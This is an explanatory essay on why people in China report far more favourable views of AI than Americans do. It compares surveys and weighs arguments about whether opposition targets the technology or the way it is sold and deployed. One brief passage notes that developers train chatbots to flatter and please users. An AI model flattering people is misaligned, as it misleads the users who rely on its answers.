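# Public opinion on AI across countries: do people oppose the technology or the way it is sold and deployed?

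## What the dispute is about and how far China and the United States differ

People in China report some of the most favorable views of artificial intelligence (AI) in the world and people in the United States some of the least favorable, although firms in those two countries build most of the leading AI systems. Pollsters have measured the difference many times, but writers disagree about what explains it. Some think Americans are hostile to the companies that sell AI and the terms on which they deploy it. Others think Americans are hostile to AI itself, and a third group thinks the difference has more to do with each country's history and politics.

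### Three surveys

Much of the argument starts from Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries that the public-relations firm ran from 17 to 27 October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Asked separately about the growing use of AI, 54% of people in China embraced it and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it.

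"Embrace" and "reject" are Edelman's labels, though, and respondents never saw them as choices. The scale's five points were resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic and passionate, and Edelman counted the first two as rejection. The 49% of Americans who "reject" AI therefore include those who picked "hesitant". Press reports such as Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) gave the figures for embrace without the scale. Americans are much cooler toward AI than the Chinese on any reading, but "rejects AI" is too strong for an unknown share of the 49%.

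The gap also varies from poll to poll. Edelman's trend figures show trust at 78% in China and 30% in the United States in November 2023. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), published a few months before the autumn poll, reported 72% and 32%. The American figure has barely moved in two years, but the Chinese figure has varied by 15 points, so the gap has ranged from 40 to 55 points.

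Age and income do not explain the gap between the two countries. Americans aged 18 to 34 trust AI more than older Americans do, but only 40% of them trust it, compared with 86% of Chinese people aged 55 and over. Edelman also asked respondents whether "people like me" were more likely to gain a lot from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) or to miss out. In the United States 54% expected to miss out, compared with 26% in China. The share was 47% among the richest quarter of Americans, higher than the 36% among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents.

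A much larger academic survey, using a different question, found a difference in the same direction. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 48,340 people in 47 countries, with between 1,001 and 1,098 people from each. A University of Melbourne team surveyed them online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with funding from the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The team asked, "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI compare to the risks?" In China, 69% answered that the benefits outweighed the risks at least slightly, compared with 35% in the United States.

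That question is about the respondent's own life, so a person could answer positively and still think AI is bad for the country. The team randomly gave each respondent one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, or AI that helps managers decide whom to hire and promote. The 69% and the 35% are averages over all four.

Concern about risks varied much less than the overall balance did. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned about possible harms. Concern was lowest in China, but even there it was 67%, and job loss was the top worry or tied for it. Countries differed more in what people expected to gain.

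The third set of figures comes from the AI Index, an annual compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) summarised the 2026 edition on 13 April. The polling company Ipsos, not Stanford, ran the main international survey, interviewing 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025 (Stanford HAI, *Public Opinion*, 2026), so the "2026" numbers are older than Edelman's. In China, 84% agreed that "products and services using AI make me excited", compared with 38% in the United States, according to an article by Rina Chandran for the news site Rest of World that FlowingData (2026) reproduced. Zilan Qian writes in the magazine Asterisk that above 85% in China and below 45% in the United States agreed that AI does more good than harm. Ipsos supplied the Chinese data directly to Stanford, and according to a footnote,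 they may not appear in Ipsos's own published reports.

All three surveys were conducted online, which in poorer countries tends to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. This problem looks modest for China and the United States. According to World Bank figures cited by Edelman, 92% of people in China and 93% in the United States use the internet, and Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remain after adjustment for age and education. A better sample would not settle whether people in China tell pollsters what they think.

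### Four things a "no" can mean

A hostile answer to any of these questions may have at least four targets:

- **The technology:** what AI does, such as making errors, imitating people or taking over decisions.
- **The firm:** a particular company and the people who run it.
- **The firm's country:** the nationality of the developer, with whatever a respondent associates with that state.
- **The rollout model:** the way AI reaches people in a country, meaning who supplies it, for what return, under what rules, and who bears the costs.

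Objections to a firm are easy to confuse with objections to how it rolls out AI. One way to separate them is to imagine a rival company taking over on exactly the same terms. Only the objections that would then disappear are about the firm itself.

People can give the same low score on Edelman's question about trust in AI for different reasons. Suppose Ruth, an invented claims handler at an Ohio insurance company, marks two out of nine. She may have watched her office's system cite a policy clause that does not exist, in which case she distrusts the technology itself and no change of owner or contract would raise her score. She may think the system is competent but its maker's chief executive is a liar, in which case she would accept the same software from another company. She may have heard that the software is Chinese and would be content with an American copy. Or her employer may have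 brought in the system without consulting anyone, let two of her colleagues go and kept the savings. In that case, she might give the same program a seven if her colleagues still had their jobs.

Some poll questions focus more on either the technology itself or the way it is sold and deployed, and answers from China and the United States differ on those questions too.

| What respondents judged | Nearest target | Source | China | US | Gap in points |
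|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Technology | Edelman | 87% | 32% | 55 |
| Excitement about products and services using AI | Technology and firms together | FlowingData | 84% | 38% | 46 |
| Trust in chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI | Firms | Edelman | 83% | 27% | 56 |
| Adequacy of current AI rules and safeguards | Rollout model | Gillespie and colleagues | 69% | 29% | 40 |
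| Expectation that generative AI will reduce poverty and narrow the income gap | Rollout model | Edelman | 73% | 33% | 40 |

The gap is 40 points or more in every row. This makes it hard to infer the cause from a poll, because dislike of AI may lower people's ratings of the executives and the rules, and anger at the executives may lower their ratings of AI.

None of these questions isolates the developer's country. Gillespie and colleagues measured confidence in big technology companies with a single item that gave Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent as examples. More than 90% of people in China had at least moderate confidence in such companies, compared with between 46% and 60% in the United States. But the two groups were quite possibly rating different companies, with Chinese respondents thinking of Tencent, for example, and Americans of Meta.

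Edelman asked people whether they agreed that generative AI is "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Among Americans, 67% of those who distrust AI agreed, as did 48% of those who trust it, which fits the idea that people become hostile to AI when it is imposed on them. But 85% of Chinese respondents who trust AI also agreed. Either people can trust AI while feeling they have no choice about it, or many Chinese respondents agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. The first explanation would weaken the inference that people are hostile to AI because they feel it is forced on them. The second would make many of the other Chinese results less reliable too.

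### Three explanations

Commentators explained these numbers in different ways. Richard Edelman (2025), who heads the polling firm's parent company, wrote that people were uneasy about jobs and that consumers could not see what AI does for them. A New York Times article, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *Where are China's AI doomers?*, suggested that the difference might come from how each country had deployed AI and how officials and executives had talked about it. Chandran's article linked the difference to trust in government regulation. That is plausible, but the Ipsos ranking on that subject printed by Stanford HAI, which puts the United States last at 31%, has no figure for China, so it cannot be used to test the idea on these two countries. Qian, in Asterisk, pointed to the Chinese population's experience of mass layoffs in the 1990s and suggested that optimism and fear among them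 may look the same to outsiders.

Most of what people have argued since falls under three views:

- **The rollout view:** people's hostility is mainly to commercial deployment and its effects on jobs and the distribution of income.
- **The technology view:** people object to what AI does, whoever supplies it and whoever profits.
- **The national-circumstances view:** attitudes to AI reflect a country's income, history, institutions and limits on speech more than its rollout model.

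The three views differ on what would happen if the terms changed. Suppose Ruth's employer offered her the same claims system with a guarantee of her job and a share of the savings. Her opinion of it should improve noticeably if the rollout view is right, and hardly change if the technology view is right. The national-circumstances view allows for a small improvement, but it implies that she and a claims handler in Chengdu would still answer very differently under identical terms, because most of the difference between them existed before either used the software. Two of the views could easily both be partly true, in which case the useful question is how many points each accounts for.

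### How experiments can separate the targets

Edelman asked people what would make them more enthusiastic about generative AI, but the answers are little help in ranking the causes of opposition, because people asked to predict their own reactions will say yes to almost any improvement. Among American employees, 59% said they would be more enthusiastic if they felt sure their employer was using it to raise productivity and not to eliminate jobs. That is not strong support for the rollout view, because twelve of the thirteen conditions on the list drew between 49% and 64% of Americans. These included clearer warnings about errors (59%), more direct benefits in daily life (58%) and a better understanding of how the systems work (54%). The exception, at 38%, was hearing fewer media stories about AI nightmares.

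A survey experiment avoids the forecast by randomly dividing respondents into groups, showing each group a different version of a text or question, and comparing the answers. Suppose 500 Americans read that an insurer will introduce AI and cut staff, and another 500 read the same text except that the insurer will keep everyone. If 30% of the first group and 42% of the second support the plan, the effect of the job guarantee is 12 percentage points. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should differ in age, politics and temperament only by chance. With groups of this size, chance accounts for about six points in either direction, so a difference of 12 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

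The Melbourne team applied the same principle when it randomly assigned respondents one of four kinds of AI, though its purpose was to cover several uses of AI rather than to test a theory of hostility. Splitting the sample makes comparisons less precise. A national sample of about 1,000 leaves about 250 people per version, and the margin of error on a difference between any two versions grows to nearly nine points.

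Such experiments have two limits here. First, researchers cannot randomly assign people to be Chinese or American. An experiment can show that a job guarantee shifts Americans' opinions by 12 points, but this would not mean that missing guarantees explain 12 points of the gap with China, since Chinese workers may not have them either. Second, readers may assume things the text doesn't say. If researchers tell Ruth that a program is Chinese, she may also assume that her customers' data will be stored abroad. She would then be reacting partly to that assumption and only partly to the program's nationality, unless every version of the text states where the data will stay.

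In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two options described side by side and choose one, usually several times, while a computer sets each feature of each option at random. The standard result is the average marginal component effect, which is how much the chance that people choose an option changes when one of its features changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

In a small invented example, the options vary in two features, the developer's country and where the savings go. Respondents make 400 choices between two options, so they see 800 options in total, and each of the four possible combinations appears 200 times.

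| Developer | Savings go to | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | the company | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| American | workers and company | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Chinese | the company | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Chinese | workers and company | 200 | 110 | 55% |

The effect of sharing the savings is the difference it makes when the developer's nationality stays the same. That difference is 70 − 40 = 30 points for an American developer and 55 − 35 = 20 points for a Chinese one. The average marginal component effect is the mean of the two, (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points. Changing the developer from American to Chinese makes a difference of 35 − 40 = −5 points without sharing and 55 − 70 = −15 points with sharing, which average −10. In this made-up public, the effect of sharing the savings is two and a half times as large as the effect of nationality.

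The averages hide how the effect of nationality varies with the terms. In the table, a Chinese label lowers support for an option by five points when the company keeps the savings and by fifteen when workers get a share, so nationality matters more once the terms are good. The size of an effect also depends on what the researchers chose to vary. If workers had received the savings as a token one-off payment, the 25-point effect might have been 5 points, with no change in anyone's principles. The 25 points also don't mean that a quarter of people, or any particular share, favour sharing, because a few respondents who care about nothing else can produce the same figure as many who care slightly.

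The experiment has a more basic problem if people oppose the technology itself. A respondent who wants no AI in the claims office must still pick one of the two options, and may well pick the one that shares the savings. Her choice then counts toward the 25 points as if sharing the savings had changed her mind. Researchers can detect her opposition only by adding a "neither" option or having people rate each option separately. Without one of these, a conjoint experiment can be used to rank the terms on which people would accept AI, but not to find out whether they would rather not have it.

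## The view that people oppose how AI is sold and deployed

The view that people oppose how AI is sold and deployed is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 the journalist Ezra Klein asked the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang whether people should fear a superintelligent AI that can copy itself, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism".

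Chiang explained this with a thought experiment, which the blog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* reproduces. He thinks that if the whole world ran on Denmark's principles, with universal health care, child care for everyone, and perhaps free college and a basic income, people would worry about a new technology "much, much less than we do now". He says that putting people out of work is "not intrinsic" to a technology, because it is companies that lay people off to reduce their costs.

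Chiang thinks that in a world like Denmark, people could judge technology on its merits without also worrying about what corporations would do with it, though he doesn't think it would become harmless. He offers no survey evidence, but researchers could test his argument by checking whether people whose income and health care don't depend on their jobs fear AI less than similar people whose income and health care do.

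Klein later amended the remark in a column that Portside reprinted as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* He added that "there is plenty to worry about when the state controls technology, too", and suggested that most fears about capitalism are really fears about "our inability to regulate capitalism". The amended view is easier to apply to China, where companies compete hard but many people may believe the government can restrain them.

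### Technical problems and incentive problems

The security writer Bruce Schneier divides complaints about AI into technical problems and problems of incentives in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay published on his website, Schneier on Security, in August 2026. The technical problems are that AI mixes up facts, lacks context and falls for simple tricks. The incentive problems concern who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether developers take content and revenue from publishers.

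Schneier gives the example of an AI assistant for a doctor. The same software could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or it could let the managers of the practice give that doctor five times as many patients "and fire the other four". Schneier proposes that companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, governments tax and redistribute the profits, and regulators enforce antitrust law. None of these remedies would change the software. He opposes pauses in research and moratoria on data centers, which he thinks miss the larger social problem.

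The technology writer Jasmine Sun gives similar examples in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, from her newsletter jasmi.news. An image generator helps a senior designer try out ideas for a brand, while a junior designer at the same firm, who draws pictures for the company blog, loses the work. A coding tool makes engineers at a growing startup more productive, and the startup keeps hiring, but a shrinking software firm uses the same tool as a reason to cut half its engineers. Sun concludes that whether AI assists or replaces people depends on the firm and its circumstances. She is less hopeful than Schneier about changing the outcome, because AI developers are under financial pressure to build systems that work without a person, and leaving the person out is usually cheaper.

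Some complaints belong in both of Schneier's groups. He counts chatbots' flattery and false confidence as technical problems, but he also says that developers choose to train models that please users. Someone who dislikes AI for these reasons will probably tell a pollster that it is unreliable, and an analyst will count the answer as an objection to the technology, even though a company chose to train the model that way for commercial reasons. An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake and count a complaint about layoffs as an objection to the employer, even though the layoffs also depended on the software working. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by sorting people's stated reasons.

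An older objection is that a technology cannot always be separated from its economic setting. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick summarises the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that some technologies require particular social conditions. Nuclear weapons, for example, need a rigid chain of command whoever owns them. If advanced AI could only come from a few enormously rich companies, then opposing concentrated wealth would in practice mean opposing advanced AI. Schneier's best answer is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on public computers, using hydropower and data licensed for the purpose. Apertus shows that a public body can build a language model without a profit motive. Schneier gives no evidence on whether people who dislike ChatGPT would feel any better about Apertus.

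### Why Americans in particular might object

In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, published in June 2026, the economist Paul Krugman applies the argument to the United States. He first argues that Americans don't normally greet new technology with hostility. The Pew Research Center found very favorable views of computers in 1999, and in 2015 it found that 71% of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, while 17% thought the effect was negative. This is good evidence that Americans don't dislike new technology in general, but weaker evidence against the view that people oppose AI itself, since they may have liked the internet for what it did and dislike AI for what it does.

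Krugman then gives five reasons for the hostility. The first is that people expect AI to destroy jobs because the companies selling it told them so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks executives made such predictions for money, to impress investors and to frighten businesses into adopting AI before their competitors did. He thinks they realized only later that they had also frightened the public.

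Sun is more charitable in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). She allows that the executives may have been honest, but blames them for giving the public messages meant for investors and recruits. Their motive makes little difference to how a worker hears the prediction, but it is unclear which view the resulting fear supports. A worker who believes Amodei is afraid partly because of what she thinks AI can do. Her fear fits the rollout view only if a guaranteed job or income would reduce it.

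Krugman's second reason is that people are forced to use AI. Employers require staff to use it, partly because financial markets reward companies that adopt it quickly, and Google put it into its search engine without an option to turn it off. The Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans' Skepticism of AI* (2026) reports that Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, made much the same point. She said that Americans seem to be "burdened with the risks and potential harms" and have little say over how others use AI, and that some go along with it only to keep their jobs. She thinks the goal in countries such as China is more to improve people's lives in areas such as health care and education.

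Americans who never use AI also pay for it. Krugman's third reason is data centers, which use a lot of electricity, water and land. Casey Newton's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (Platformer, 2026) adds higher consumer prices. AI companies are buying so many memory and storage chips that Apple has raised the prices of some laptops and tablets by as much as 25%, and Microsoft has announced that an Xbox will cost $100 to $150 more. Newton thinks these costs are growing faster than the industry's efforts to cover them, such as offers to pay for increases in electricity bills. This is the simplest case for the rollout view, because people can resent a higher electricity bill without having an opinion about language models.

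The other two reasons are the public's loss of trust in technology companies, which Krugman says had happened by 2022, and the association of AI with very rich men. These seem to be objections to the companies rather than to how AI is sold and deployed. But Sun notes that many people she talks to group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech". If people distrust every company that could realistically supply AI, switching suppliers will not reassure them, and their distrust of the companies becomes hard to separate in practice from their dislike of the rollout.

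Sun calls the resulting politics AI populism, which she defines as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". She says AI populists don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are somewhat safer, because they object to a change that billionaires are imposing on everyone else. In an extreme case, someone fired 13 shots at the Indiana home of Ron Gibson, a local councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had told residents at a planning meeting to expect 300 new jobs, but they had kept booing.

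Sun thinks the conflict can end peacefully only with a "grand bargain" that deals with the public's main fears and redistributes the gains, although she admits she doesn't know what it would contain. She relies on the historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people's attitudes to new technology depend on how it affects their incomes. Few people had reason to oppose the telescope, which let astronomers do something new, but hand-loom weavers opposed the power loom because it did their work. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with her, Sun also thinks unions once gave factory workers a way to negotiate over automation and that today's office workers have nothing similar.

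The booing in Indiana fits this argument poorly, because a promise of 300 jobs is the kind of term that is supposed to soften opposition. The residents may not have believed the promise, or may have expected the jobs to go to other people. But if AI populists reject the project itself, as Sun's definition implies, some of them will reject it even when offered jobs or other gains. Only experiments that vary those offers can show how many.

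### How deployment differs in China

Alex Lo, a columnist for the South China Morning Post, bluntly argues the international version of this view. In *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version*, Lo (2026) argues that people who run China's government and companies feel some duty to workers and the public, while American technology executives don't mind where AI leads as long as they come out on top. He begins with American students booing graduation speakers who praised AI, and with the technology industry announcing more than 123,000 job cuts in the first months of 2026, over 65% more than a year earlier.

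The layoffs don't show that AI is to blame. Newton points out that layoffs often have several causes and that some executives attribute them to AI because they hope the stock market will approve. Still, graduates who read that the largest investors in AI are laying people off can understandably connect the two.

Vivian Wang reported for The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities. Technology companies offer medical chatbots that help people avoid long hospital waits, and they have built assistants into apps people already use to find restaurants or choose shoes. Some companies have given away cash and luxury cars to attract users. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told Wang that people find these services interesting and useful, while unemployment and inequality still feel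 remote.

The legal differences are at least as large. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes them in detail, based on interviews with specialists in Chinese law and labor.

| Part of the rollout | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of leading firms | Everyday applications | The most advanced models and general intelligence | The Star |
| Price | Most leading models are free | Users pay for the full features of leading chatbots | The Star |
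| Dismissal | Employers need a legal reason | Employers usually need no reason | ChinaTalk |
| Data center sites | The state or a village owns the land, and neighbors have little leverage | Owners can refuse to sell, and neighbors can sue | ChinaTalk |

The last row does not favor China's residents. A student who did field research in Guizhou, a province with many data centers, told ChinaTalk that locals were indifferent to them and saw "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us". The United States is also building far more data centers. But a Chinese homeowner who objected would have few ways to act on it, so the absence of protest is weak evidence that people find the terms fair. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *Democracy vs data centers* (2026) that China's top-down construction led to overcapacity and canceled projects, and that local resistance protects Americans from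 the same waste.

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, also issued a national plan for getting AI into use, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually shortened to AI+. One stated aim is for all the people to share in the fruits of AI development, according to a bilingual text of the plan. Its best-known targets are penetration rates of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Wang's article instead describes these figures as shares of Chinese society. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the plan offers no guidance on how to measure penetration.

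American officials also intervene in AI, but for security reasons. In 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from serving two of its models to foreign nationals because of a security weakness, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone until the department relented, as Newton describes. The restriction may make the country safer, but it gives an office worker in Ohio no job protection or useful service.

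Chinese regulation reaches further into daily life. Since 2022 the government has issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labeling of AI content. Some parents told Wang that they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government wouldn't allow harmful ones. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) finds that these rules handle consent and personal data fairly well but place no limit on the state. Klein raised this danger in his addendum to Chiang, and survey questions about trust in AI may not detect it.

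### The court ruling on a worker replaced by AI

The most concrete evidence for Lo's contrast is a case from Hangzhou, a center of China's AI industry. According to Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, a man whom the court identified only as Zhou earned 300,000 yuan (about $43,900) a year checking the accuracy of language models' answers. When an AI system took over his work, the company offered him a lower position with a 40% pay cut. He refused, and the company ended his contract, citing AI's effect on the role and a reduced need for staff.

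Zhou won in arbitration. The company sued and lost, then appealed and lost again. In an article dated 28 April 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court explained that the company was neither shrinking nor in difficulty, and that AI had not made it "impossible to continue the employment contract". The court also found the alternative job unreasonable because of the pay cut.

The reasoning depends on who chose the change. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in the objective circumstances behind it, but only if the change was unforeseeable and beyond the control of both sides. Adopting AI doesn't qualify because it is a voluntary business decision, according to a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. In an earlier case, which the Beijing authorities publicised in December 2025, an arbitration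 panel ruled for a mapping worker on the same ground and said that the company was shifting the cost of technological change onto its employee.

If Ruth's insurer had been in Hangzhou instead of Ohio, her two dismissed colleagues would have had a good legal claim. Under American law they would usually have none, because employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason.

The ruling protects workers less than the headline of Swezey (2026), *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, implies. A company in real financial trouble could still cut staff, and an employer might lawfully move someone to another job on reasonable pay. The courts also awarded Zhou compensation, so a company that expects to save more than it would have to pay can still replace people. One judgment also doesn't bind other Chinese courts as an American precedent might. ChinaTalk explains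 that the authorities select "representative cases" and publicise them when they want to send a message, and a dispute they would prefer to keep quiet may get no attention. Sheehan guesses that officials see the rule as a way to slow layoffs and gain time.

The government went further on 23 October 2026, when the State Council's General Office published guidelines on AI and employment. The full text, carried by the news site Ifeng as *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), asks officials to control the scope and pace of AI in labor-intensive industries and to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. Officials must also assess the risk to jobs when they review certain projects that could displace many people. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) adds that the guidelines call for better ways of distributing income as AI advances.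 But Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that companies are only "encouraged" to warn affected staff in advance.

Yicai also quotes Wang Song, a lecturer at the Communist Party's central training school, on periods of industrial change in which workers fall behind. He said the root of the problem is the "production relations" around a technology, not the technology itself. Chiang makes almost exactly the same argument about American capitalism, whereas Wang Song was discussing a problem that China has to manage.

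### What differs if Chinese companies also want profits

China's rollout is commercial too. Alibaba, ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan are giving AI away to compete for users. Afra Wang's *Mandate of AI* describes a tour of almost every major Chinese AI laboratory, in which nearly every team admitted fearing ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. The founder of the robot maker Unitree says he builds humanoid robots because it makes money, and in May 2026 his company was trying to raise about $610 million on the Shanghai stock exchange. Sheehan expects the profit motive to keep directing Chinese AI unless the state intervenes very heavily.

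Chinese companies also advertise the replacement of workers. At a pharmacy that a robot runs around the clock, staff of the robotics firm Galbot told Sun that the robot, unlike people, needs no training, sleep or breaks. If such claims were enough to turn the public against AI, as Krugman's first reason suggests, they should have some effect in China too. One difference may be the audience, since a sales pitch to visitors reaches fewer people than a prediction of 20% unemployment in the national press. Afra Wang also noticed that robotics founders preferred to talk about solving labor shortages, which is what the government wants to hear.

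Defenders of the comparison can reply that the important difference is who decides what the future should look like, not who owns the companies. Afra Wang argues that the industry decides this in Silicon Valley, while in China the state decides and uses the industry as one of its instruments: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." The Chinese government is responsible for questions about jobs and inequality, so executives rarely raise them in public. The state also has a financial stake in the industry, since a government fund created to finance computer chips became the lead investor in the AI developer DeepSeek, at a valuation of $50 billion.

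*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces this arrangement to the late 1970s. Since then, China's leaders have treated technology as the main engine of development and left private companies to build much of it, and most citizens have seen the results in their housing, health care and transport. In Bequelin's account, people accept that ByteDance makes money because they expect the government to set limits and expect to get something useful themselves.

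The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Chiang's remedy for fear was a safety net, and China's is thin. ChinaTalk reports that gig workers, self-employed people and rural residents miss out on many benefits, and that Xi Jinping has warned against "welfarism". By Chiang's reasoning, Chinese workers should be among the most frightened in the world. So anyone who thinks state direction explains Chinese optimism can't also hold, without qualification, that economic insecurity explains American fear.

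Similarly, being forced to use AI may make Americans angry, but it evidently doesn't have that effect everywhere. According to Sun, most Chinese office workers assume that AI is here to stay and try to master it so that they don't fall behind their competitors. This may be why so many of Edelman's Chinese respondents trusted AI even though they felt it was being forced on them.

Chinese people sometimes object to how AI is deployed. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan, where Baidu runs robotaxis, complained in a public letter that technology firms were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Technology was supposed to improve life, the company wrote, but people at the bottom could no longer get enough to eat. The complaint became a leading topic on Chinese social media after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, and several people in China's AI policy community told Sheehan that the episode made officials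 take job losses seriously. The letter is some of the best evidence for the rollout view because it was about income, and the drivers would have had the same grievance if the cars were perfectly safe. It also shows that robotaxis, one of the visible services that supposedly make Chinese people optimistic about AI, can have the opposite effect on drivers who lose work to them.

It is hard to know how common such grievances are. Wang's article describes censors removing posts about self-driving car crashes, and *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) attributes the lack of resistance to "control, not consent".

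A more serious problem for the comparison is that the surveys came before the measures meant to explain their results. Edelman's figure of 78% for trust in AI in China dates from November 2023, almost two years before the AI+ plan. The Melbourne and Ipsos surveys also came before the plan. All three pollsters had finished before the Beijing arbitration became news, and the Hangzhou ruling and the October guidelines came later still. None of these policies or rulings can have produced the optimism that Lo and others use them to explain. China's older law on dismissal could have contributed, and so could decades of watching the state deliver railways, hospitals and cheap phones. But people would have brought that experience to AI whichever companies supplied the technology.

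## The view that people oppose AI itself

The Wuhan taxi drivers were angry about losing income, but people who hold this view think much of the hostility in the United States is toward AI itself. They think these opponents would still object if AI took nobody's job and a charity supplied it for free.

### What people expect AI to do to them

Some of the best survey evidence that people oppose AI itself is about human abilities. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 American adults whether growing use of AI would make people better or worse at four things. The respondents belong to a panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every American adult has a chance of being selected.

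| Ability | AI will make people worse | AI will make people better | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 37 |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 21 |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 9 |

Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports similar results from another survey, in which majorities were negative about AI's effect on creativity and relationships.

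The differences between the rows support the view that people oppose AI itself more than the totals do. Much the same companies supply the AI in every row, so distrust of those companies can't easily explain why the balance of opinion is five times as negative for relationships as for problem solving. Respondents seem to be judging what AI does in each case. Kennedy and colleagues found the same pattern when Pew asked what AI should be allowed to do. 74% of Americans would give AI at least a small role in forecasting the weather and 66% in developing medicines, but 73% want it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

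Loss of skill is the fear people describe most vividly. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin about one schoolteacher's answer, which expressed the worry that children would leave the difficult work to AI and never go through "the struggle of what real learning is". On this argument, children acquire a skill by practising it, and a tool that does the work for them takes away that practice, no matter who owns it.

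Yam pointed out that people may once have said the same about calculators, which schools now accept even in advanced mathematics, but added that nobody thought calculators were changing humanity. Wiblin said using AI for hours a day made him feel more mentally active, and he understood the fear only when he imagined his own child never having to do a task alone.

People also want humans to make certain judgements. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), some of the 302 participants considered an AI that upholds existing moral rules, and the others considered one that makes moral decisions itself. The average preference for AI was 47 in the first group and 34 in the second. In the second group, 52% said moral decisions need a human because they are emotional, subjective and complex. But 35% of the first group cited AI's lack of ulterior motives as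 a point in its favor. They might have been less reassured if reminded that a company would be selling it.

People object to synthetic media because it can deceive them. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of Americans think it is very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a person or AI made a picture, video or text, and that 53% have little or no confidence that they can. A faked photograph is just as deceptive when a volunteer makes it with free software. However, the journalist Jason Koebler, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), attributes some of the flood of AI content to people who run automated accounts "for the sole purpose of making money", so a less commercial internet might contain fewer fakes.

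Polls don't always separate two kinds of complaint about control. When 57% of Americans told Kennedy and colleagues that they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, they were describing the rollout, and a reliable way to opt out might satisfy many of them. Other people fear that nobody will be able to control the systems, and job guarantees and lower prices would not address that fear. According to Wiblin's summary of Pew's surveys, 13% of the public would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 51% of AI experts. The YouGov poll described in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* suggests that many people would rather nobody built the most powerful systems.

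### Patel's argument about automation

Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Verge, thinks Americans dislike AI because it treats their lives as something to automate. In his 2026 essay *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, he blames "software brain", his term for the habit of seeing the world as a set of databases to control with code. To people with this habit, Uber is a database of cars and riders, and a person's life is a collection of emails, appointments and workouts that would be more useful if the systems holding them were connected.

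Patel accepts that this way of thinking works well in business, where much of the work is already collecting data and acting on it. He thinks it fails elsewhere because AI is only useful to people who put more of their lives into a form that software can read, which most people don't want to do. He says AI "flattens them" and that he "can't imagine a reward that would make it worth it for anyone" to turn themselves into a database.

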